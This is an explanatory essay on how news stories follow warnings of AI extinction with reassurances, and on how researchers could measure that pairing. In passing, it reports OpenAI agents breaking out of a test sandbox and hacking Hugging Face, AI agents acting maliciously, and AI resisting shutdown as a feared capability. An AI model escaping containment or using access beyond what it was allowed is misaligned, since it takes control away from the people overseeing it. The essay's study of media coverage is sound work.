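# Reassurance in news coverage of AI risk and its effect on public concern

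## What does it mean to reassure readers about AI risk?

In news coverage of artificial intelligence (AI), reassurance is the practice of following a warning with a claim that the danger is distant, unlikely, exaggerated or under control. The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Many involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. AGI is a loose term, as Veiga (2026) told Associated Press readers in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, and people who argue about when AGI will arrive often mean different things by it.

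A short invented report has all the parts:

> A researcher who quit a leading AI company last week warned on Tuesday that the technology could wipe out humanity within ten years. Helen Marsh said the company was building systems that nobody there knew how to control. She called for a halt to the training of more powerful models. Other experts urged calm. "Today's chatbots can't reliably book a train ticket," said Peter Lund, a professor of computer science. "Human-level AI is decades away, if it ever comes."

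Lund's reassurance comes after Marsh's warning, so readers leave with his view. The reporter wrote "other experts" but quoted only Lund. His remark about today's chatbots doesn't address Marsh's warning, which was about systems that companies might build over the next ten years. His "decades away" does contradict her, but he gives no grounds for it and she gets no chance to reply. The reporter didn't examine Marsh's claim either, and never asked how AI would do the killing or where the ten years came from. Readers learn that two qualified people disagree, but they have little except the order of the quotes to help them decide who is right.

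Everything from "Other experts urged calm" onward is a reassurance frame, the part of a news report that follows the description of a danger and presents that danger as distant, unlikely, exaggerated or under control. The term applies whether or not the reassurance is justified, and Lund may be right.

News reports combine warning and reassurance in different ways. In September 2026, editors in Pittsburgh put both in one headline, CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real," but dire warnings are misplaced*. Later that month, for CBS News' *AI risks*, the correspondent David Pogue talked to three people about the dangers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and asked Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google's AI program, whether to take talk of threats to humanity seriously. Reassurance can also come from outside science. Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split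 Silicon Valley*, set researchers' fears against the Pentagon's rejection of them, and Veiga closed with President Trump, who had played down the need for his administration to check AI development while granting that some regulation was necessary. Some editors leave reassurance out of the headline and summary, as in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

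Researchers have no settled name for this pairing. Political communication scholars use the term "competitive framing" when two contrasting frames reach the same audience, and *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) applied it to AI. The paper's hopeful frame, however, was "social progress", which presents AI as improving people's lives. A technology can improve lives and still be dangerous, so a message about benefits doesn't by itself reassure readers about risk. Persuasion researchers call a message "two-sided" if it gives arguments for and against a claim, and "refutational" if it also answers the opposing argument. Media critics use "false balance" when a reporter gives two positions equal weight although the evidence or expert opinion strongly favors one. That term assumes one side is right, so it is a poor label for the pairing in general.

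### Frames and their effects

Bingaman and colleagues, among others, use the definition of a frame from Entman's *Framing* (1993). A writer who frames a subject picks out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and makes them more salient, in a way that favors a certain view of what the problem is, what causes it, who deserves blame or what anyone should do. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. Writers can make a point salient by repeating it, by tying it to a familiar symbol, or by where they put it, and Lund's place at the end is a small example of placement.

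Entman also distinguished "scattered oppositional facts" from a real challenge to a text's dominant frame. In AI news, one reassuring sentence at the end of a long article is a scattered fact if the headline is about extinction and the picture shows a red-eyed robot. A warning is likewise a scattered fact in an article that calls the fears overblown in its headline and mostly quotes three unworried professors. A researcher who records only whether an article contains a warning and a reassurance would score the two articles alike.

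A framing effect, by contrast, is a change in opinion caused by which considerations a message stresses. Entman illustrated it with an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the first program was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to the second, which was a gamble. When the same outcome was described as 400 deaths, only 22 percent did. News stories rarely differ only in emphasis. Lund's remarks include new claims, true or false, so a reader who is reassured by them may be responding to information rather than emphasis.

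*News Framing Effects*, a guide to research in the field, extends the idea beyond opinions to behavior. In a review of the research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) concluded that framing is powerful but that its effects are not inevitable, because people can reframe an issue for themselves. So even a careful count of reassurance frames in newspapers cannot by itself establish what readers came to believe.

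### Six kinds of reassuring claim

Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traced the alarm about AI in autumn 2026 to Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. Coxon resigned on September 8 and accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (work on making AI systems act as people intend), then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Several of the replies below come from columns and interviews, where people have room to state in full what a news report would reduce to a sentence or two.

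Claims about *time* are the mildest, because someone who makes one can accept the danger in full and dispute only the date. On September 9, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) asked in Axios whether doomsday is possible yet and answered, "We're not there yet." Scribner listed what AI would have to get much better at, such as long-term planning and resisting shutdown. Unlike Lund, Scribner immediately countered the reassurance with recent cases of AI agents acting on their own and maliciously. A day later, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told newsletter readers that they need not worry about extinction by 2030, which does not rule out extinction in 2045.

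Another kind of reassurance is about *capability*, the claim that today's AI is too dumb to be dangerous. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made this claim in Seoul on October 12. Park (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported for the South Korean outlet iNews24 that LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. He added that AI reproduces knowledge people have already built up, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software matters because AI systems are software, and many of the warnings are about systems that improve themselves. LeCun also gave a premise that Lund left out, arguing that AI advances gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear. Without a premise like this, a description of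 current AI has no bearing on future AI. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, went further in an interview with Libération on October 4. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is itself a science-fiction term.

Reassurance about *probability* usually rests on the claim that most experts doubt the danger. On September 14 the local television station ABC7 Chicago ran *Chicago AI experts say concerns about humanity's demise are overblown* (2026), in which computer scientists from the University of Chicago and Northwestern judged fears of an imminent threat largely exaggerated, though they thought caution warranted. But the answer depends on which experts one counts. Scribner's collection of estimates ranged from 99.99 percent, given by the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, to LeCun's view that an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear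 one. Hinton, who offered 10 to 20 percent, called all such figures wild guesses. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), published in November, reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People can want a slowdown for many reasons, so the survey doesn't measure the odds of extinction, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that only a fringe is worried.

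A fourth kind of reassurance is that AI can be controlled because safeguards exist or could be built. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for AI models and data. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published by Fortune on October 1, that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that he had no concerns about them. But this one was not prevented, and LeCun himself blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold the agents. That explanation offers little reassurance unless readers expect the companies to do better next time.

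Some writers reassure readers by turning attention from the danger to the *motive* of the person describing it. Serazio (2026) argued in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, a Fortune commentary published on October 9, that talk of doom helps to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it, because a technology that could end civilization must be worth a great deal of money. Serazio conceded that the risk can still be real, and rightly, since a warning can be both self-serving and true. The science writer Philip Ball took a harder line in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a Prospect essay presented under the charge that the AI industry itself imposed the extinction story. Not all reassurers agree that the warnings help to sell AI, and LeCun told Forlini that they were the worst marketing campaign imaginable.

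Finally, some writers reassure readers about *priority* by arguing that the real harms are elsewhere. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published on September 14 in The New World, pointed to fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations and deepfakes, and cited the policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's worry that existential claims make a convenient smokescreen for them. Franzen was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people than of AI doing it unprompted. This kind of reassurance calms readers about one danger by alarming them about another. It also doesn't establish how large the first danger is, since a risk can rank below others and still be far too high.

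### Counterarguments, low-risk findings and advice

Readers can be calmed by a substantive counterargument as well as by mere reassurance. Ball's column gives an example from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Reporters had described the OpenAI model as having "gone rogue". Mitchell pointed out that engineers had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Ball added that the operators could have switched it off at any time if they had been paying attention. This argument takes a piece of evidence for the warning and explains it another way, which gives others something specific to answer. Veiga acknowledged that people had disabled some guardrails but still thought the episodes reflected one of the biggest fears about AI, and a worried researcher could add that nobody had told the model to use the gap it found.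 Readers can follow that exchange and take a side, whereas Lund's "decades away" gives them no argument to assess.

Accurate information that a risk is low is a separate case. This year's International AI Safety Report, which over 100 independent experts advised on, found that current systems show early signs of some relevant abilities, but that these are too weak for AI to escape human control. A reporter who passes this on is informing the public, and if people feel better afterwards, their relief is justified. But the finding covers only current systems, and Veiga also reported that the experts called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". An article that omits this uncertainty and writes "AI" instead of "current systems" would mislead readers about the risk a decade from now.

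"Doom" is also ambiguous, as Scribner noted, because some speakers use it to mean literal extinction and others use it to mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Good evidence against one of these outcomes is not evidence against the others.

Advice on what can be done may also steady people, but it takes the danger for granted. Veiga reported calls from experts for better testing by AI companies and for more dialogue between the United States and China. Compare the control claim. "Companies have this in hand" gives the reader a reason to stop thinking about the matter, whereas "companies should test more before release" gives a reason to ask whether they do. (Whether such advice keeps frightened people from giving up is a question for theories of efficacy, the belief that an effective response exists and that one can take part in it.)

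### What a study can measure

To ask whether reassurance "works" is to ask about at least six outcomes, and a study seldom covers them all.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Perceived probability | How likely is it that AI will destroy humanity? |
| Worry | How worried are you about that? |
| Priority | Where does AI rank among the problems government should deal with? |
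| Policy support | Should government slow the development of the most powerful systems? |
| Behavior | Have you contacted a representative, joined a campaign or changed how you use AI? |
| Trust | Do you believe what researchers, companies or reporters tell you about AI? |

Journalists tend to use "concern" for the first three together, but the word is better kept for worry, because the three don't always go together. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent can worry far less than someone who puts it at one in a thousand.

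People's behavior doesn't always match their beliefs about AI risk, either. In October 2025 the polling firm YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53 percent answered somewhat or very likely. In the same poll, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, treated this contrast as a puzzle about why nobody has acted. The puzzle is partly resolved by the fact that "somewhat likely" can mean almost anything, and that a person who thinks AI may kill everyone can still find it useful for writing emails. Giving up chatbots wouldn't make that person safer, either. In an epidemic people can wash their hands and stay home, but there is no obvious precaution an individual can take against human extinction, so behavior is probably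 the outcome least closely tied to what people believe.

The six kinds of claim should affect different outcomes. A reader who sees a 20 percent chance of catastrophe this century and learns that it could not come before 2070 can keep the same estimate but worry less and give the issue lower priority. A motive claim first affects trust, and its effect on policy views could go either way. A reader who decides that AI companies frighten people for profit may stop listening, or may want a regulator to scrutinize those companies much more closely. Ball's priority claim came with a demand for urgent legislation, so someone he persuaded might fear extinction less and support AI laws more. A pollster who asked that reader only about laws would wrongly conclude that the column had alarmed them.

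A study by Bingaman and colleagues has a similar limit. In March 2020, they showed 1,936 American adults short statements about AI, one of which included the idea that it "could spell the end of humanity". They then measured only policy attitudes: support for developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. A participant who was badly frightened by the statement but still thought government should fund the research would have appeared unaffected.

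## How often does AI coverage pair a warning with a reassurance?

No published study appears to have counted how often AI coverage pairs a warning with a reassurance, so the frequency is unknown. Researchers have carried out many content analyses of AI news, in which they systematically code a large number of items to measure how often given features occur. *The coverage of AI in the news media* (Sanguinetti, 2025) reviews 55 of these analyses, which measured tone, topics, sources and differences between countries. It describes none that recorded whether a reassurance followed a warning.

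"How often" can also refer to either the share of all AI articles or the share of articles that contain a warning. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 articles about AI warn of extinction, and 24 of those 30 also reassure. The pairing then appears in only 2.4 percent of AI articles, so a regular reader of AI news seldom sees it, but it appears in 80 percent of the articles that warn of extinction. Critics who complain that reporters always soften warnings have the 80 percent in mind. Existing research puts a rough limit on the first share and provides almost no evidence about the second.

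### Warnings, tone and speakers

Existential warnings are rare in AI news as a whole. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected 42,853 English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to find the articles that described effects of AI, list the negative effects in each and sort them into categories. Of the 16,312 articles with at least one negative effect, 7.24 percent mentioned existential risks, compared with 50.6 percent that mentioned societal risks such as job losses and election deception, and 32.9 percent that mentioned legal and rights-related risks such as privacy violations.

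That is about 1,180 articles, or 2.8 percent of the whole collection. An existential warning followed by a reassurance can't be more common than existential warnings are, so at most about 2.8 percent of the articles in this sample contain the pairing. This limit is approximate because the model may have mislabeled some articles. Allaham and colleagues kept only categories in which the model caught at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had found, and if it missed the other 30 percent here, the share would be about 4 percent. In a few categories the human coders also disagreed with more than a third of the model's labels, and a similar error rate here would lower the figure. Any number of the articles with existential warnings, from none to all, may also contain a reassurance.

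*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a similar study by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It uses a standard list of risks with a single category for "AI system safety, failures and limitations". Twenty percent of the American articles touched on this category, which includes both AI that is too weak and AI that is too strong. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning ones wrote about the annihilation of humankind. Allaham and colleagues left how outlets frame these risks to future work.

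For *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) had three graduate students code 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal on 40 variables. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 46 percent of them, AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, and in 37 percent the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent, and writers who used them tended to criticize them as unrealistic hype. No other content analysis comes as close to a finding about how often warnings and reassurances are paired. It suggests that these newspapers usually belittled the idea of superintelligence when they raised it. But Vicsek and colleagues give no count, and a writer can dismiss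 superintelligence without first quoting anyone who fears it.

Vicsek and colleagues call the coverage cautious, meaning that writers doubted what AI can do. Fifty-three percent of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and writers complained that AI had fallen short of expectations more often than they made grand promises for it. Writers who doubt AI's powers are often reassuring about its dangers. Some of the articles even presented slow progress as good news because it preserves jobs. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American news stresses caution more than innovation or collaboration. Given those alternatives, "caution" there presumably means wariness of AI rather than doubt about what it can do.

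João Magalhães and Rik Smit found a different pattern in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that all three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate impacts, and repeatedly described AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Describing the impact as unavoidable undercuts the reassuring claim that human-level AI may never come, though it is neither a warning nor a reassurance in itself.

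Older research found more positive coverage. Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues reviewed 30 studies and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing", a result that Rasmus Kleis Nielsen relied on in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Researchers disagreed about the trend. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) recounts that Chuan and colleagues (2019) found American coverage from 2009 to 2018 mostly positive but growing more negative, whereas a larger study of British and American news from 1980 to 2020 found coverage growing more positive.

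*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. Coverage rose tenfold, and writers linked AI more closely with danger. Roe and Perkins (2023) found that British headlines from the first months of 2023 leaned toward sensationalism and had more about dangers than benefits. AI used to be mainly a business story and is now partly a story about danger, so reporters have many more warnings to answer. Most of the counts stopped too early to show how reporters answer them now. Both samples that Allaham and colleagues used end in October 2024, nearly two years before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and set off the alarm of autumn 2026.

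Several researchers have looked at whom the articles cite. In a 2018 study of British coverage that Nielsen described, 33 percent of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia, and nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample of 208 American articles, 155 cited someone from a company, 134 a researcher or other expert outside companies, 35 a politician or official, 32 a former company employee and only 8 an activist. Costs dominated in 56 percent of the articles that cited former employees, against 30 percent of those that cited people currently at a company. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of the articles in which everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, but in only 12 percent of those in which nobody cited did.

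Reporters also rely on a small pool of experts. Ryazanov and colleagues describe a study of 30 years of British and American news in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. If that still holds, a count of reassurances may largely reflect how often reporters quote the same few people.

More recent studies of who speaks in AI coverage come closer to this question but don't answer it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, analyzed the sources that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal quoted and whom the two newspapers held responsible for causing and solving AI's ethical problems. The newspapers assigned responsibility to society more often than to individuals, but this doesn't show whether anyone told readers that the problems were under control. Horvathova's master's thesis on AI as an existential threat in British news, *Sci-Fi-Pilled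 Male Myth-Making*, set out to identify the main voices behind that story and the voices missing from it. It used critical discourse analysis, a close reading of language and power that doesn't aim to measure how often something appears.

### Is the coverage alarmist?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has analyzed public discussion of technology for two decades, wrote in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that dystopian depictions of AI have far outweighed utopian ones. Nielsen, by contrast, concluded that coverage is "anything but dominated by negative angles and critical voices". Both can cite data, and differences in where those data come from explain much of the conflict.

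Weiss-Blatt's main figure is from Roe and Perkins, who found that only 13 percent of their British headlines concerned positive uses of AI. The other 87 percent may include neutral headlines as well as alarming ones. The headlines date from January to May 2023, when ChatGPT was new. Nielsen's figures on sources date from 2018, when few people outside the field had used a chatbot capable enough to cause concern.

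The choice of newspapers can reverse the result. Nearly half of the articles that Vicsek and colleagues coded came from The Wall Street Journal, a business paper, where benefits dominated in 58 percent of articles and costs in 27 percent. Costs dominated in 50 of the other 108 articles (46 percent) and benefits in 37 (34 percent).

Paywalls also affect which articles get studied. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post, while their list includes the Daily Mail, The Sun and the New York Post. For the 27-country study, Allaham and colleagues could download only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls. Studies of elite newspapers and studies of free sites therefore cover news read by rather different audiences.

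Headlines are probably the main reason for the disagreement. An editor would likely put "AI could wipe out humanity, former insider warns" above the invented report in which Helen Marsh warned of extinction and Peter Lund called human-level AI decades away. Someone who coded only that headline would record pure alarm and miss the reassurance at the end of the article. Editors sometimes put both in the headline, as CBS News did in Pittsburgh, but they seldom have room. Rutgers University's *Samuel and Colleagues Examine the Rise of AI Phobia* (2025) describes an analysis of nearly 70,000 headlines that examined how outlets' systematic use of alarmist language feeds negative views of AI. An early version, *Fear of Artificial Intelligence?*, appeared in March 2024, so the headlines probably come mostly from the first wave of excitement over ChatGPT. Even a perfect count of frightening headlines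 would not show what the articles went on to say.

Weiss-Blatt's better argument is about readership. A Guardian journalist reported that a piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios, and an essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out. A content analysis normally gives every article equal weight. If frightening articles get several times the readers, the news people see is more alarming than what outlets publish. These examples are a few popular articles rather than a sample, but they point to a real limitation of counting articles without accounting for readership.

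Weiss-Blatt also argues that outlets quoting warnings of catastrophe rarely mention effective altruism and rationalism, the two overlapping movements that in her view are behind the warnings, or the billionaires who fund them. She wants reporters to ask who is issuing the warnings and who funds their work. Reporters who took this advice would often pair the warning with a claim about motive, which some readers would find reassuring. She doesn't give a count of how often reporters already do this.

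Nielsen's evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because most of the positive coverage is about products and economic benefits. An article about software that reads X-rays quickly doesn't reassure a reader who fears extinction, because it has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control.

### Why tone scores miss the pairing

Suppose two newspapers each publish ten articles about AI risk, and a researcher scores each warning −1 and each reassurance +1, adds up the scores in each article, and then averages the article totals.

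| | Newspaper A | Newspaper B |
|---|---|---|
| Articles that only warn | 5 | 0 |
| Articles that only reassure | 5 | 0 |
| Articles that warn and then reassure | 0 | 10 |
| Average tone | 0 | 0 |
| Warning articles that also reassure | 0 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Newspapers A and B have the same average tone, even though A never pairs a warning with a reassurance and B always does. The spread of the scores would distinguish them, because A's articles all score at the extremes and B's all score zero. But it would not distinguish B from a third newspaper whose ten articles are about the price of computer chips. Those articles contain neither warnings nor reassurances, so they also all score zero.

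Labels such as "balanced" have the same weakness. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study that sorted AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks and effective accelerationism (a movement that favors developing AI as fast as possible). Marsh and Lund's report could plausibly fit under "existential risk" or "balanced risks". If it were labeled "balanced risks", it might be grouped with an article that weighs lost jobs against new medicines and never mentions extinction.

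The published coding schemes treat that report oddly. Vicsek and colleagues would count extinction as a cost of AI, but also Lund's remark that chatbots can't reliably book a train ticket, because it describes a shortcoming. Lund's attempt to reassure would thus make the article look more negative. His other remark, that human-level AI is decades away if it ever comes, might make it look less negative. The coders treated possible and certain outcomes alike, except when an article claimed that an outcome was unlikely. A coder might therefore leave out Marsh's warning and count only the remark about train tickets as a cost.

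In that study, 49 percent of the articles mentioned both costs and benefits, with one side dominant. The costs and benefits in an article may concern different things, so this figure doesn't measure how often coverage pairs a warning with a reassurance. For example, an article might mention bias in hiring software and then praise AI's contribution to medicine, which wouldn't reassure a reader worried about bias.

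The two studies by Allaham and colleagues exclude the reassurance at an earlier stage, because GPT-4o listed only the negative effects in each article before sorting them into categories. The list would include Marsh's warning but not Lund's reply, so the article would look the same as one in which nobody had answered Marsh.

Ryazanov and colleagues analysed individual sentences, keeping only those that explicitly mentioned AI. From the invented report, they would keep the first sentence, where Marsh warns that the technology could wipe out humanity, and the last, where Lund says that human-level AI is decades away. They would drop the four sentences in between, including "Other experts urged calm", which marks the shift from warning to reassurance.

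*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, by Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, has the coding scheme best suited to identifying the pairing. They examined Swiss, German, British and American news from November 2020 to November 2022, and recorded which actors spoke, which frames they used and which positions they took. Marsh would fall under "boon and bane", on the apocalyptic side. Lund would fall under "scientific and technical uncertainty", which covers claims that AI's possibilities are limited or its development too slow. In principle, one could count the articles in their data that contain both frames. But the uncertainty frame also covers the idea that AI is a black box with an unclear future, which isn't reassuring, so someone would have to reread the passages.

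Zai and colleagues also ran an automated analysis alongside the human coding. The software detected topics fairly reliably but was poor at identifying individual positions. It overestimated the role of politicians, because an article can name people without quoting them, and underestimated that of journalists, who can make claims without being named. Journalists supplied a considerable part of the context in these articles, and they often deliver the reassurance themselves. In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) ran a story about a fellowship that supported online creators in making videos about AI's impact on society, including the risk of catastrophe. The story then told readers that most AI experts in academia and industry see "no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the entire species". A search for the names of reassuring experts would miss this passage because it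 names none.

### How to count it

To measure how often warnings come with reassurances, a researcher would need to code individual claims rather than whole articles. They would mark every warning, then look for any reassurance about the same subject and record its content, who offers it, where it appears in the article and whether anyone responds to it. The record for the invented report would look like this.

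| What the coder records | Entry for Marsh and Lund |
|---|---|
| Harm and date in the warning | Extinction, within ten years |
| Who warns | A named former employee of an AI company |
| Grounds for the warning | None beyond her experience at the company |
| Kind of reassurance | Capability ("can't reliably book a train ticket") and time ("decades away") |
| Who reassures | One named professor, introduced as "other experts" |
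| Position | End of the article |
| Does it address the same danger? | The first remark no, the second yes |
| Grounds for the reassurance | None |
| Does anyone answer it? | No |

The row on grounds for the warning is meant to help the researcher hold both sides to the same standard. The count would be slanted if the researcher faulted Lund for giving no reasons but overlooked that Marsh gave hardly any.

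With a few hundred such records one could work out how many warnings meet a reassurance, how often the reassurance comes last and how often the person who warned gets to reply. One could also see which kinds of claim reporters favor, and whether they add them to well-supported warnings as readily as to weak ones, as one would expect if they were simply following a norm of balance. The reverse count is just as necessary. Reporters also put warnings after reassurances, as Axios did when it followed "We're not there yet" with recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously. (Whether a counterpoint changes readers' minds is a matter for experiments, such as the one in Obozintsev's 2018 thesis.)

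Real articles are harder to code than the invented one. The Inquirer's sentence could count as a claim about probability, because it denies that there is scientific support, or as a claim about time, because it denies only that the danger is imminent. Improve the News' *Tech CEOs, AI Experts Warn of Existential Risk* includes a pairing by design, because the site sets out contrasting "narratives" for each story. Under the heading "techno-skeptic narrative", one short paragraph calls AGI "still a long ways off, if attainable at all", accuses experts of fear-mongering and complains that they distract the public from nearer harms. Coders need a rule for whether to count this as one reassurance or three. The sensible rule is probably to count the passage once and record every kind of claim it contains, since otherwise one columnist who makes many claims would add more to the total than several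 reporters.

Two people should code the same articles independently, and the researcher should then check how far they agree. Raw agreement can flatter them. If 90 percent of warnings come with a reassurance, two coders who mostly tick "yes" will agree most of the time without reading very closely. Researchers therefore often use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

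An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two coders disagree about 10 of 100 warnings, alpha depends on how many of the warnings have a reassurance. If about half do, chance alone would produce disagreement roughly 50 percent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.50, or 0.80. If 90 percent do, chance would produce only about 18 percent disagreement, and alpha falls to about 0.45. Vicsek and colleagues report values generally above 0.80, but their coders made simpler judgments than whether a remark addresses the same danger as the warning before it.

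Language models could do much of the reading if people check a sample. In the six-country study, GPT-4o scored 0.90 against human coders, where 1 is perfect, at sorting negative effects into seven broad categories. It scored 0.60 with the longer, finer list in the 27-country study. Newer models are far more capable, but deciding whether Lund has answered Marsh is a subtler task than recognizing a privacy violation, so a researcher would have to test them on it.

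The choice of articles matters as much as the coding. A good sample would mix business papers, tabloids, free sites and subscription sites, cover autumn 2026, and keep headlines separate from the text beneath them. It would also need a rule for duplicates. Ryazanov and colleagues removed 4,827 complete or near-complete copies, which makes sense for studying how reporters write. But if 200 local papers print the same wire story, its closing reassurance reaches 200 sets of readers. A study of what the public sees should count that story 200 times or, better, weight each copy by its audience.

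None of this would be very expensive. If about 3 percent of AI articles contain an existential warning, a random sample of 10,000 would include around 300 such articles. That is enough to estimate, to within about six percentage points, what share of them also contain a reassurance.

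## Why do reporters add a reassurance, and when is it false balance?

The reporter in the invented story had mostly respectable reasons for putting Peter Lund after Helen Marsh. Nobody seems to have systematically asked AI reporters why they add reassurances, so any explanation has to rest on older research about newsrooms and on what journalists wrote in autumn 2026.

The oldest reason is the norm of quoting the other side. In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), the sociologist Gaye Tuchman described how newspaper reporters dealt with claims they couldn't check. In one of her examples, a senator makes a claim about American and Soviet missiles. The reporter can't verify the claim before the deadline, but can verify that the senator made it and ask the secretary of defense for a reply. Printing both statements makes it hard for critics to accuse the newspaper of taking sides. Marsh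 is in the senator's position and Lund is in the secretary's.

A reporter could find out in an hour how long Marsh worked at her company and whether she still owns its shares, but nobody can determine that quickly whether a machine that doesn't exist yet would obey its makers. The communication researchers Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters observed in 1992 that reporters use balance as a substitute for checking, because even trained science writers rarely have the time or expertise to test what scientists tell them.

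Reporters may also want to avoid frightening people. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, recalled a friend on the arts beat asking what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, hadn't told the public what to do, and Forlini complained that such warnings leave people anxious and unsure how to respond. A reporter with no advice to pass on may offer comfort instead. Editors, however, have a commercial reason to run frightening stories, which can draw more readers. Together, these motives would produce stories with a frightening headline and a calming last paragraph.

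Some writers distrust companies that warn about their own products. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology critic Karl Bode described a round of stories about Anthropic calling for a pause in AI development as "a lot of free marketing". A skeptical quote lets a reporter pass on a warning without seeming gullible. But this suspicion fits a company's announcement better than a resignation. In posts reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon denied that the warning was a marketing stunt and said that executives tone down their fears for the press. Forlini noted that he also gave up his Anthropic shares.

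Finally, skeptics are easy to find. Gary Marcus published a rebuttal two days after Coxon resigned. Five days later Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, called Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and referred readers to Marcus. But worried experts were just as easy to find that week. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. The availability of skeptics explains why reporters can easily get a reassurance, but not why they put it last.

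Of these reasons, the wish to calm readers and the suspicion of companies both favor reassurance. A reporter who only wanted balance, or only lacked the expertise to choose, would add a warning to a reassuring story as readily as a reassurance to an alarming one.

### The climate precedent

In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff examined how the balance norm had affected coverage of global warming. They sampled 636 articles published between 1988 and 2002 in The New York Times, The Washington Post, the Los Angeles Times and The Wall Street Journal, and coded how each treated the question of whether people were causing the warming. About 53 percent of the articles that took up the question gave roughly equal attention to human causes and natural fluctuations. Another 35 percent included both but stressed the human contribution. Only 6 percent presented human causes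 alone, and about as many stressed doubts about the human contribution.

Climate scientists were not split in that way. The United Nations' climate panel had recognized a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995, and in 2001 it concluded that people had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. The Boykoffs called balance a bias because each article could be scrupulously fair to both sides while the coverage as a whole misrepresented the science. No reporter had to favor the skeptics for this to happen. (They coded articles, so what such coverage does to readers is a question for experiments.)

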